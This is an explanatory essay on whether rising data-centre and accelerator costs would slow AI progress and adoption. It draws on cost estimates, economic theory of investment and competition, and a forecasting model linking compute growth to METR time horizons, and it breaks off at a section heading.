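# Does AI progress slow when hardware becomes more expensive?

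## What data centres cost and why the cost might matter for AI

An AI data centre is a building, or a campus of buildings, that houses the computers on which companies train and run artificial intelligence models. Most of the computation happens on accelerators, which are chips built for the calculations that AI needs. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), and Google makes its own, called TPUs. Manufacturers mount accelerators in servers, and servers in tall cabinets called racks. The rest of the site supplies the racks with electricity and removes their heat. The industry gives the size of a site in watts. One gigawatt is enough for around a million American homes, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates how much AI hardware exists and who uses it. The computing power itself is usually called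 compute.

The largest owners of data centres, known as hyperscalers, are chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Capital expenditure (capex) is the money a company puts into long-lived assets such as servers and buildings. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had more than $210 billion of capex in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 per cent on a year earlier, with $720–740 billion expected for the full year.

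In a common argument about the pace of AI, data centre costs rise, so companies build less, and less compute is available. Models then improve and spread more slowly, which shifts the balance between rival nations, especially the United States and China. The argument depends on all five steps, and any one of them can fail while the others hold.

A rack can become more expensive while each unit of compute inside it becomes cheaper, in which case the cost that matters for AI has fallen. If compute does become more expensive, companies that expect large revenue from AI may pay the higher price and build as much as before. Something other than cost may also limit how much they can build. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said on a podcast that his company had AI chips it could not switch on because it lacked finished buildings, according to Rzeczpospolita's *AI pożera Amerykę. Gigantyczne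 centra danych potrzebują już własnych elektrowni*.

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, would not necessarily have less compute if less data centre capacity were built. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute probably had access to less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025, so in principle they could outbid other users for a larger share of a smaller total. A better model also doesn't always need a bigger training run. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, Epoch AI estimates, although GPT-5's whole development, including experiments, probably took more.

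The balance between rival nations shifts only if costs rise unequally or hurt one side more. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates that building a 400-megawatt data centre costs about $2.4 billion in China and $4 billion in the United States, and identifies hardware as the biggest American advantage. Higher construction costs and higher chip prices would therefore affect the two countries differently.

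### Where a dollar of data-centre spending goes

Servers take about 52 per cent of a data centre's capital cost, storage about 12 per cent and networking about 1.5 per cent, according to *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington. The remaining third or so pays for the building, its power supply and its cooling. The paper had funding from an industry association, but the shares come from the consulting firm McKinsey.

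Semiconductors account for up to 87 per cent of the value of an AI server and about 80 per cent of the value of storage. From these shares, CSIS calculates that about 54 cents of every dollar spent goes to chips, with 45 cents in servers and 9 cents in storage. For the building, cooling and power equipment, CSIS uses a figure from the research firm SemiAnalysis of about $10 million per megawatt, or $10 billion per gigawatt.

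Hardware makes up a larger share of the cost in newer estimates. BofA Global Research put the full cost at $49 million per megawatt in an October 2026 note, with computing equipment accounting for 78 per cent, according to CNA's *Data center spending to more than double to $2.1 trillion by 2028*. The brokerage Bernstein reached a similar total in June 2026 by pricing Nvidia's newest rack part by part and adding the cost of the building around it, according to 卜's Chinese financial news article *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*.

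| Estimate, per gigawatt | Computing equipment | Building, power and cooling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, November 2025 | $30 billion | $14 billion | $44 billion |
| Bernstein via 卜, June 2026 | $32 billion | $15 billion | $47 billion |
| BofA via CNA, October 2026 | $38 billion | $11 billion | $49 billion |

These totals look closer than they are because they use different definitions of a gigawatt. Epoch AI counts only the electricity that reaches the servers, while Bernstein's $47 billion is per gigawatt for the whole site, including cooling. On Bernstein's basis, Epoch AI's figure is closer to $30 billion. The newer, more expensive generation of racks explains only part of the gap, because Bernstein's figure for the previous generation is already about $40.5 billion.

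A cost breakdown can be out of date within one product generation, as storage shows. Another Bernstein breakdown, described in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, puts storage at only 1–1.5 per cent of an AI site's budget, based on about $20,000 of storage hardware per rack. McKinsey's 12 per cent covers traditional data centres as well. But according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*, a rack of Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation carries about $1 million or more of flash storage, while the rack of two years before carried almost none.

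Running costs are small by comparison. Bernstein estimates that a one-gigawatt site's power bill is about $1.3 billion a year, even at a high electricity price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Depreciation, the value that the equipment and buildings lose each year, is about $7.9 billion. So when a data centre becomes more expensive, the most likely cause is the price of chips and memory. Builders may have to wait for electricity, which matters more than its price.

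### Purchase price, cost of capital and hourly rent

People who say that "compute has become more expensive" may mean any of three prices, and these do not always move together.

Morgan Stanley estimates that a Vera Rubin rack costs about $7.8 million, according to Tom's Hardware, compared with about $4 million for the preceding model. Memory makes up a quarter of the new price. Bernstein's estimate is $9.1 million, because it expects the fast memory stacked beside each accelerator to cost about three times as much by 2027, when the racks ship in volume. On either estimate, the price of a rack has roughly doubled, while its peak computing speed has risen 3.5 times, from 720 to 2,520 quadrillion low-precision operations per second. A buyer therefore pays about 35 to 44 per cent less for each unit of peak compute than a generation earlier. The fall would have been steeper if memory had stayed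 at its old price.

Owners must also cover the cost of capital, the yearly return that lenders and shareholders require. A $1 million server that lasts five years costs its owner $200,000 a year if investors require no return, and about $250,000 a year if they require 8 per cent. Economists call this yearly cost of holding an asset its user cost. Epoch AI applies the same arithmetic to a hypothetical one-gigawatt site with Nvidia's GB200 servers. Each dollar spent on servers and networking costs 24 cents a year, and each dollar spent on the building costs 13 cents. The whole site costs about $8.5 billion a year, but this would rise to about $13 billion if the servers lasted three years and fall to $7 billion if they lasted seven.

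For many AI developers, the price of hardware is the hourly rent of an accelerator. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains. They rent it from hyperscalers and from neoclouds, which are younger, usually indebted companies whose business is renting out accelerators. One neocloud, Nebius, raised its on-demand rate for Nvidia's H100 chip from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour on 1 October 2026, and for the newer B200 from $7.15 to $8.50, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Reported rates differ between sources. The data firm Silicon Data put the H100 at just under $2 an hour in January and close to $3 by August, as reported in 聯合新聞網's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升*. Large labs negotiate private contracts, often for years ahead, so a change in the posted rate may take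 a long time to reach them.

A model's estimated cost can differ twentyfold depending on how its hardware is priced. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the hardware behind GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost $800 million to buy. The training run used up only a small part of that hardware's life, and the value lost during the run, plus the energy, came to $40 million. Estimates based on public cloud rental prices were, on average, about twice as high as those from this second method. A newcomer would need to find the $800 million before it could start, while $40 million is closer to what the model cost a company that went on using the machines.

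Cottier and colleagues assumed in their calculation that an accelerator loses about 28 per cent of its value each year as better chips arrive. The market in 2026 has not followed that pattern. Before late 2025 most observers expected rents for the H100's generation to fall considerably once the next generation became widely available, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Instead, customers booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September 2026. By October even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than in January, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, which cites Ornn data by way of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. That firm invests in technology companies and so has reason to welcome the finding, but Silicon Data's figures show a similar trend. If old chips hold their value, owning a new one costs less per year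 than its purchase price suggests, and a company can rationally buy more hardware at a higher price.

### Why the cause of a price rise matters

A price can rise because something costs more to provide (a supply-side rise) or because buyers want it more (a demand-side rise), and the two have opposite implications for AI.

A tariff is the simplest supply-side case. It raises the price of a chip without improving it, so a dollar buys fewer chips. CSIS estimates the cost of several tariff scenarios and describes even moderate ones as a tax on American AI ambitions. A memory shortage similarly means that a dollar buys fewer servers. Nvidia has told some of its largest customers that servers with its AI chips will cost over 15 per cent more in many cases from early 2027, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly warns biggest customers of 15% price hikes on AI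 servers*.

Suppose that a new model lets a company earn twice as much from every hour of accelerator time. The company bids more for those hours, which raises rents and gives data centre owners a reason to build more data centres. In this case compute has become more expensive because AI has become more useful, and the higher price does not imply slower progress.

Price alone doesn't show whether a rise comes from supply or demand. Quantities can help distinguish them, because a purely supply-side rise leaves buyers with less compute than they would otherwise have had, while a demand-side rise brings more into use. In practice the two happen together. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026) reported in April that the cost of renting Nvidia chips had risen about 48 per cent in recent months, although supply had grown. Vlad Galabov, an analyst at the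 research firm Omdia, pointed to both fast-growing use by AI agents and shortages of power, memory and chipmaking capacity.

Demand for AI helped cause the memory shortage that server buyers experience as a supply-side price rise. Memory makers moved production towards the kind that AI accelerators need, which takes up roughly four times the silicon area of ordinary memory, leaving less capacity for other kinds. Rents for old chips are somewhat better evidence of whether demand is raising prices, because the cost of making an A100 years ago cannot explain why its rent went up in 2026. They are not a clean test either, because more expensive new servers push some customers towards old ones, which also raises the old rents.

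This is why a simple correlation between the price of compute and AI progress proves little. In 2026 rents and hyperscaler spending rose together, but this does not mean that high rents cause building. Causation can also run the other way, since a better model can raise the price of the chips that run it. Spending figures can also mislead, because they are price times quantity. If servers become 15 per cent more expensive and companies order the same number, spending on servers rises 15 per cent without one extra machine. A firmer answer requires what economists call a natural experiment, in this case a price change whose cause is unrelated to how useful AI has become, such as a tariff or an interest-rate rise meant to curb inflation.

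### Progress, adoption and the three uses of compute

"Slower AI" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to progress in what the best models can do or to adoption, meaning who uses models and how much. A lab might train a highly capable model but lack the accelerators to offer it widely, while an older, cheaper model spreads through thousands of offices. Expensive hardware could slow either progress or adoption and barely affect the other, depending on which use of compute companies cut.

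AI companies use compute mainly for training, experiments and inference. Training is the long calculation that produces a finished model. Experiments are trial runs and other research that staff use to find out what is worth training. Inference is running a finished model to answer requests, and companies measure and price it in tokens, which are short pieces of text.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of models it released. Most of the rest went on experiments, basic research and generating artificial training data. The split is approximate because Epoch AI combined press reports of OpenAI's total compute bill with its own estimates of what each released model cost to train. Even so, research and development compute cost about ten times as much as the final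 runs, far more than Cottier and colleagues had earlier assumed when they took developing a model to need 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run. The two ratios are not quite comparable, because a year's research spending also covers work on ideas that are used in later models or never used.

Inference has since grown. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI split its compute about equally between research and development, including training, and serving around one billion users. OpenAI's total capacity roughly quadrupled that year.

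A lab that can afford less compute than it planned must therefore choose whether to cut training, experiments or inference. If it shortens the final training run, its next model will be worse. If it runs fewer experiments, it will make discoveries later, and the harm will be harder to see. If it cuts inference, customers will be affected immediately, but progress may not slow, at least until lost revenue shrinks the research budget. Early in 2026 OpenAI scaled back its video generator Sora to free compute for its core services, and in April users of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code were hitting their usage caps sooner than expected, as Broadband Breakfast reported. Price records alone would not show that kind of shortage, because those customers ran into a limit on use rather than a higher bill.

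## Economic theory on how buyers of compute respond to its price

Whether a lab has to make such cuts depends on how it responds when compute becomes more expensive. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought falls when the price rises by one per cent.

Suppose the price of compute rises by 20 per cent and nothing else changes. A lab that needs a fixed number of accelerators may buy as many as before and spend 20 per cent more, so its elasticity of demand is 0. A lab with a fixed budget can buy only 1/1.2 of what it had planned, or about 17 per cent less, so its elasticity is 1. A lab with an elasticity above 1 also cuts its budget, because some projects that were barely worth their cost no longer are. In general, the new quantity is the old one multiplied by 1.2 to the power of minus the elasticity.

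| Price elasticity | Compute bought after a 20 per cent price rise | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | up 20 per cent |
| 0.5 | down 9 per cent | up 10 per cent |
| 1 | down 17 per cent | unchanged |
| 2 | down 31 per cent | down 17 per cent |

The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If the stock keeps growing at that rate, a 17 per cent cut puts it about two months behind schedule. The delay remains about two months if the price rises once and stays high. It gets longer only if the price keeps rising or the growth rate also falls.

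*Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026), which models how much power AI will need, assumes that demand for AI computing has a price elasticity of 0.2 to 0.7. At those values, a 20 per cent price rise would reduce the amount of computing bought by between 4 and 12 per cent. The paper justifies this range on the grounds that compute and electricity are a small part of the value of AI services and that demand for other online services responds little to price. The range was not measured from AI buyers, and it applies to computing services rather than chips.

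Increases in hardware prices pass through almost in full to the cost of providing AI services. Capital recovery makes up about 87 per cent of the cost of inference over four years of ownership, according to *Stranded Compute in AI Inference Workloads* (2026), so a 20 per cent rise in capital costs would make inference about 17 per cent more expensive to provide. This applies to new machines, since owners have already paid for their old ones and a higher price for new chips gives them no reason to switch those off.

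### The yearly cost of owning chips and buildings

A company deciding whether to buy servers compares the revenue they will bring in each year with their user cost. In its simplest form, the formula is:

user cost = price × (cost of capital + depreciation rate)

The depreciation rate is the share of its value that an asset loses in a year. Take a server that costs $1 million and loses 20 per cent a year. If the cost of capital is 8 per cent, the server costs its owner $280,000 in the first year, made up of $200,000 in depreciation and $80,000 in capital costs. If the cost of capital rises to 10 per cent, the total rises to $300,000, or by about 7 per cent. For a $1 million building that loses 5 per cent a year, the same change raises the first-year cost from $130,000 to $150,000, or by about 15 per cent. A 20 per cent rise in the purchase price raises the yearly cost of either asset by 20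 per cent.

The yearly cost of owning short-lived chips is more sensitive to their price than to interest rates. The cost of capital would have to rise from 8 to 13.6 per cent to increase a server's yearly cost as much as a 20 per cent price rise does. For the building that houses it, a rise to 10.6 per cent would be enough. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt site contains $30 billion of computing equipment and $14 billion of everything else. Raising the cost of capital by two percentage points would increase such a site's yearly cost by about 9 per cent, while a 20 per cent rise in the price of the computing equipment alone would increase it by about 16 per cent.

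The right depreciation rate is disputed. Kshirsagar and Chen (2026), in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, argue that accounting depreciation doesn't match the actual useful life of AI hardware, and that the mismatch works like a subsidy because it lets companies charge low prices while their accounts look sustainable. If a server loses a third of its value each year, its user cost is 41 per cent of its price, and the same two-point rise in the cost of capital raises that user cost by only 5 per cent.

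The fuller formula in *The Hall-Jorgenson Model of Investment* also includes taxes and expected price changes. Corporate tax raises the user cost and an investment tax credit lowers it, but both scale the whole cost, so the percentages above don't change. Expected price changes matter more here. If buyers think a new server will cost 15 per cent more next year, they can expect today's server to be worth about $920,000 after a year instead of $800,000. Owning it for that year then costs $160,000 instead of $280,000. An announced price rise can therefore lead companies to order sooner, so that prices and orders rise together for a while.

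In the same model, the amount of capital a company wants is proportional to its output divided by the user cost, which implies an elasticity of 1. Estimates for business investment in general range from close to 0 to above 1, so for AI an elasticity of 1 is only a convenient assumption.

The formula also assumes that the company can borrow any amount at a known rate. In practice, lenders often limit how much they will lend. A company that has used all its credit must buy 17 per cent fewer chips after a 20 per cent price rise, however profitable the others would have been. The formula leaves out uncertainty as well. A company can postpone an order to see whether demand for AI lasts, but it can't easily undo a purchase of specialised hardware. It may therefore want an expected return well above the user cost before it buys, and a higher price puts more money at risk.

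However, expected returns were very high in early 2026. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) puts the price of an Nvidia rack with 72 accelerators at about $3 million and estimates that an AI data centre pays for itself in about a year at on-demand rents. If its capital costs were 20 per cent higher, it would need about 14 months. These figures assume that customers pay on-demand rates all year, so an owner with idle machines or cheaper long-term contracts would wait longer. Even so, a 20 per cent price rise would not stop many purchases. SemiAnalysis reported at the time that customers kept the accelerators they had rented despite price rises, which is consistent with compute being worth more to them than its rent.

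### Whether cheaper AI raises spending on compute

After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, Epoch AI argued that more efficient training would increase spending on chips, though many commentators expected it to reduce demand for them. Epoch AI's argument is about falling costs, but the same reasoning suggests that rising costs would reduce spending.

Epoch AI treats better algorithms as a price cut for AI. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, has fallen by a factor of about three each year. Whether total spending then rises depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily AI can replace other things people pay for, such as human labour. If the elasticity is above 1, AI is a gross substitute, and a fall in its price leads buyers to shift enough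 spending towards it to increase its share of the economy. Its share shrinks if the elasticity is below 1, which makes AI a gross complement.

Epoch AI gives two reasons to expect growth. Better algorithms raise the performance a large training run can reach, which makes large runs more attractive, and cheaper AI can take over work that companies now pay people to do.

In the textbook version of this model, spending on AI relative to everything else is proportional to the relative price of AI raised to the power of one minus the elasticity of substitution. With an elasticity of 2, halving the price doubles relative spending. A 20 per cent price rise cuts relative spending by 17 per cent and the relative quantity by 31 per cent. If efficiency raises compute spending because AI is a strong substitute, then more expensive hardware should lower it for the same reason.

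Better algorithms may make that effect hard to see. If algorithmic efficiency triples in a year while hardware becomes 20 per cent more expensive, the hardware cost of a given level of performance still falls by 60 per cent, compared with 67 per cent at constant hardware prices. AI would keep getting cheaper and spending on it could keep rising, though by less than it would have otherwise.

The evidence that AI is a gross substitute is weaker than the theoretical argument for it. Satya Nadella invoked the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases total consumption of it. Epoch AI points out that most studies of energy find no such increase, and looks at the history of computing instead. The economist William Nordhaus found that the real cost of computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers rose from a negligible share of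 US GDP in 1959 to about 1 per cent by 2000. The share declined after the dot-com crash, and Epoch AI put it at about 0.6 per cent in 2025. Epoch AI concludes that computing was a gross substitute at first and later became a gross complement, possibly because consumer markets filled up, since someone who already has a mobile phone has little use for a second.

This history doesn't isolate the effect of price, because computers also gained new software and networks between 1959 and 2000, which would have increased spending even if computation had not become cheaper. Epoch AI's evidence from deep learning has the same problem. Spending on compute rose more than a thousandfold as algorithms improved, but models also gained abilities that no earlier model had. Epoch AI's argument that demand for AI will not saturate as demand for phones did depends on a forecast that AI will automate much of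 human work. Spending on AI could then replace spending on wages, which make up about 60 per cent of US GDP, a hundred times the share of computing hardware.

The energy modellers' elasticities of 0.2 to 0.7 imply that cheaper computing reduces spending on it unless incomes or new uses raise demand, which is the opposite of Epoch AI's view. Both views could be right about different uses. Suppose a human worker does a task for $50. If AI does it for $1, a 20 per cent price rise doesn't change the buyer's choice. If AI does it for $48, the same rise takes the price to $57.60 and makes the human worker cheaper. How much demand falls depends on how many uses are close to that threshold, which neither source measures.

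### Dwarkesh Patel's scarcity argument

In 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in a blog post that compute could become many times more expensive because models will generate more revenue per chip. He gave himself two hours to write the post and left several sub-questions open.

Dwarkesh notes that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, while a leading lab's compute grows about threefold. If both trends continued, Anthropic would earn about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and each unit of its compute would have to bring in more than three times as much revenue as a year before. Labs could achieve this by raising their margins, or by moving compute from training to paying customers, which they don't want to do. If they relied on margins alone, those would have to reach the mid-90s in per cent, which he finds implausible. He therefore expects the price of compute to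 rise a lot. His calculation assumes that revenue reaches $1 trillion and isn't evidence that it will, and he says that the trend may not continue.

The supply side of Dwarkesh's argument is easier to check. He breaks the threefold yearly growth in compute into 1.4 × 1.2 × 1.8. The 1.4 is Moore's Law, the long-running improvement in chips. The 1.2 comes from new chip factories, which depend on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that will be in short supply until at least 2030. The 1.8 comes from AI taking advanced chipmaking capacity away from phones and other devices, which can't go on for long. Dwarkesh expects AI's share of production on N3, one of the most advanced manufacturing processes, to rise from 60 to 86 per cent by the end of 2027, a total increase of only 1.4-fold. Without this shift, compute would grow about 1.7-fold a year.

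To show how high the price could go, Dwarkesh imagines a model as good as a human software engineer that runs on the equivalent of one H100. He says that at current pay for engineers, the chip should rent for more than $250,000 a year, or 15 times the spot price. That multiple implies a spot price of about $1.90 an hour. At the rate of nearly $3 an hour that Silicon Data reported for August 2026, the multiple would be closer to 10.

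Dwarkesh thinks that expensive compute would help the leading labs, partly through the Alchian–Allen effect. When the same fixed cost is added to a good product and a mediocre one, the good one becomes relatively cheaper. Suppose one lab charges $3 for a task and a lab with a weaker model charges $1, each on top of $2 of compute. The better model costs $5 in total, 67 per cent more than the weaker one at $3. If the compute costs $20, the totals are $23 and $21, a difference of only 10 per cent. The weaker model loses even more of its price advantage if it needs more compute for the same result.

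Leading labs can also outbid other buyers. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel said that compute costs about $10–15 million per megawatt and that Anthropic had earned as much as $50 million per megawatt. A lab with that margin can absorb a 20 per cent price rise, while a company earning $16 million per megawatt may have to stop buying. Epoch AI calculates that if Anthropic and OpenAI start with a fifth of the world's compute and quadruple theirs each year while the total triples, they will hold about 80 per cent within five years. Until then, expensive compute could price out many users while barely affecting frontier development.

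Dylan Patel doesn't think AI labs could take around 70 per cent of the world's compute in 2028 at current prices. He says they would have to pay $25–50 million per megawatt, because other companies can already make money by running freely available models on rented chips. He also notes that the labs earn less per megawatt when safety concerns or regulation keep them from releasing their best models. Such high prices should in principle increase supply, but he expects chip suppliers to react slowly and to be short of capital.

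One objection Dwarkesh raises himself is that millions of artificial engineers might reduce what one engineer is worth. He answers that economists generally don't find that skilled immigration has this effect, although AI may arrive too fast for the comparison to hold. Another objection is that the ecologist Paul Ehrlich lost a bet with the economist Julian Simon that a basket of commodities would become more expensive between 1980 and 1990. Dwarkesh thinks compute is different because its supply is much harder to expand, and adds that Ehrlich would have won in some other decades. He expects that robots will eventually make computers from sand and copper, and that compute will then be cheap again.

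Readers of Dwarkesh's post found a more serious weakness, which is that the $250,000 is what the work would be worth to a buyer, while the chip's rent depends on how that value is split between the chipmaker, the data centre owner, the lab and the customer. Competition between labs could pass most of it to customers. Fortune (2026) reported that effective token prices fell by 38 per cent at OpenAI and 22 per cent at Anthropic from the start of August to early September, and Evans, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, asks whether competition between frontier models will continue to hold prices down. Shortages of chipmaking equipment could still keep rents high, but the forecast would then rest on limited supply, and the engineer's salary would add little support for it.

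Readers also doubted Dwarkesh's claim that expensive compute would price out many current uses, such as making short videos. The compute needed for a given quality of output keeps falling, so today's uses could become cheaper even if chips cost more. Epoch AI expects a compute shortage to raise the price of frontier models, while everyday users move to smaller models that soon match today's best.

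The price rise in Dwarkesh's scenario comes from demand, unlike the 20 per cent rise in the table, and buyers would still use every chip the factories can make. If AI progress slowed in his scenario, the cause would be the limited growth in the number of chips, and high prices would be a symptom.

### When rivals keep buying

Competition is a common explanation for why AI companies would keep building at higher prices. *The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami, 2026) describes their position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company's best choice leaves all of them worse off. A large company loses money if it invests too much, but could lose its business if it falls behind. Fortune (2026) quotes a similar view, that Amazon can't recover anywhere near the full cost of its AI additions from customers but would lose its cloud business if it dropped out.

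A made-up example shows how this can bring the elasticity down to 0. Two companies split a $100 billion market equally, and each can build a full fleet of servers for $20 billion. A company that builds only half a fleet while its rival builds a full one saves $10 billion but loses $30 billion of revenue. If the price of servers rises by 20 per cent, cutting back alone saves $12 billion and still loses $30 billion, so both companies still build full fleets. The price would have to triple before either had a reason to cut back alone. If they could agree to cut back together, both would save money and keep their half of the market.

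This result depends on the choice being between a full fleet and half of one. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race in which labs can buy any amount of compute. A lab's chance of winning is its share of the total performance of all labs, and performance is proportional to compute raised to a power β. The paper is about safety, but without the safety terms its equations imply that each of n identical labs spends β(n − 1)/n² of the value of the prize on compute, whatever the price of compute. With two labs and β at 0.5, each spends an eighth of the prize, so a 20 per cent price rise cuts each lab's compute by 17 per cent and leaves its chance of winning at one half.

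In this model the labs spend money only because they are rivals, and their elasticity is still 1. Rivalry can greatly increase how much labs buy without making them ignore the price. They would ignore it only if some other condition held, such as a minimum scale below which a lab drops out of the race. Jensen and colleagues' model doesn't allow labs to enter or leave, so it can't capture that effect.

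The effect of a higher price also depends on whether it reaches every lab. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies how much of their compute three racing labs put into making models more capable. When one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the lab falls behind and the race continues. This result illustrates the incentive but does not measure it, because Gan set the strength of competition so that each lab would choose to put half its compute into such research. The model also has no compute price. A tariff or memory shortage that affects all labs equally differs from one lab's restraint, because each lab can buy less without falling behind the others. If only one of the two labs in Jensen and colleagues' model paid 20 per cent more, it would still buy about 17 per cent less compute, and its chance of winning would fall to about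 48 per cent.

Competition for customers can make companies more sensitive to costs. *Power Couple?* (2026) models two AI developers that choose how capable to make their systems and then set prices. Competition can reduce what each developer earns from extra capability, and the capability they choose then depends more on the supply of renewable power than it would with a single developer.

A company also can't keep buying compute to keep up with its rivals once it runs out of money. If Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta kept their 2026 building plans after a 20 per cent price rise, they would need about $145 billion more. The leading hyperscalers already spend most of their operating profits on capex, according to Epoch AI, so much of the extra money would have to come from lenders or shareholders.

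*The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, models companies competing for a few dominant positions. It finds that they invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount, and about three times that amount where demand is less elastic. Companies can therefore keep buying well after the spending has stopped making sense for the industry as a whole, but debt makes them vulnerable if revenue disappoints. AI hardware has few other uses, so companies forced to sell it would take large losses. Fortune (2026) reports that the BIS warned in its annual report that disappointing returns could make investors withdraw financing suddenly. Companies that couldn't raise money would then have to cut back, even if their rivals didn't.

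A high price can also lead a lab with plenty of chips to rent them out, because a lab that uses its own chips gives up the rent. Epoch AI reported that in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. xAI was still planning a large expansion of Colossus 2, so it had not stopped competing, but meanwhile a competitor was using many of its chips.

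## Forecasting models of how far less compute slows AI progress

If a higher price leaves labs with less compute, how much AI progress slows depends on how closely it follows compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model this relationship in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure progress by time horizon, a measure developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to complete software tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months.

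OpenAI's compute for research and training also grew exponentially, at nearly the same rate. Whitfill and colleagues estimated it from tax filings and Epoch AI's data, partly guessing which chips the company used. Two steady trends don't prove that one causes the other, so the paper adds a theory of why they would grow together.

### How compute turns into longer tasks

The theory starts from what a finished model can do:

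time horizon = F(A × C)

Here C is the compute used for training, and A measures how efficiently algorithms use it. Their product is called effective compute, so doubling A has the same effect as doubling C. F can be almost any function.

Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute:

rate of improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is experimental compute, λ sets how much additional experiments help, and β accounts for good ideas becoming harder to find. If a lab doubles its experimental compute once and then keeps it constant, its algorithms improve faster for a while, and then the improvement slows again. To keep them improving by the same percentage every year, the lab has to keep adding compute.

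In the long run, A therefore grows λ/β times as fast as E. If training and experiments each take a constant share of total compute, the two equations combine into one:

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

The new term γ is the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1 per cent and algorithms stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at about 0.45, and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. These estimates give a multiplier of about 0.9, which fits the nearly parallel trends. If the multiplier stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

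The slowdown would come in stages, because less training compute weakens the next model directly, while running fewer experiments affects algorithms only gradually. With these numbers, each accounts for about half of the effect, so halving compute growth would at first slow the time horizon's growth by about a quarter. Whitfill and colleagues expect most of the remaining slowdown to take months rather than years to appear.

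### The test on Llama and Qwen models

The proportional rule holds only if γ stays the same as training compute grows. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because models within a family share algorithms and differ mainly in size. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does, and inferred the Qwen models' time horizons from benchmark scores.

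Whitfill and colleagues had 30 data points, spread over about four orders of magnitude of training compute. Fitting a single slope to all of them gave an R² of 0.906, where 1 would mean a perfect straight line with the same slope in every family and on every benchmark. The line flattened for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same amount of text, which left the largest models with too little data for their size. When they replaced each model's actual compute with the least that could have reached the same training error, the R² rose to 0.949.

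The model fits well, but this is a weak test, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider it decisive because it covers only two families. A version of the model with diminishing returns to compute fits slightly better, at 0.972. Because the test holds algorithms constant, it also can't show whether experimental compute drives algorithmic progress, and about half of the predicted slowdown depends on that.

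### The forecast delays

Whitfill and colleagues based their scenario for future compute on OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. Under those projections, OpenAI's compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. They describe the scenario as mainly illustrative.

A model that completes one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033 in this scenario, compared with 2029 if compute growth continues. A model that completes them with 80 per cent reliability arrives seven years later than under the simple trend. The delays are longer for harder milestones because models reach the easier ones before compute growth slows. The milestone of one-week tasks at 50 per cent reliability is delayed by only about two years. If compute has diminishing returns, however, that delay grows to seven years, so the other delays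 would probably be longer too.

The model leaves out both human and AI researchers, so it rules out a self-sustaining software loop, in which AI systems improve their successors' software fast enough to keep progress accelerating without more compute. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers, halving compute growth reduced the time horizon's growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. They assumed that OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. AI systems could expand the effective research workforce much faster, which would make progress less dependent on compute.

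The forecast also assumes that the compute a dollar buys will keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate. More expensive hardware would break this assumption. The predicted delays come entirely from slower growth in OpenAI's spending, so they exclude the effect of a tariff or a memory shortage, which would add to the delay.

### One price rise or many

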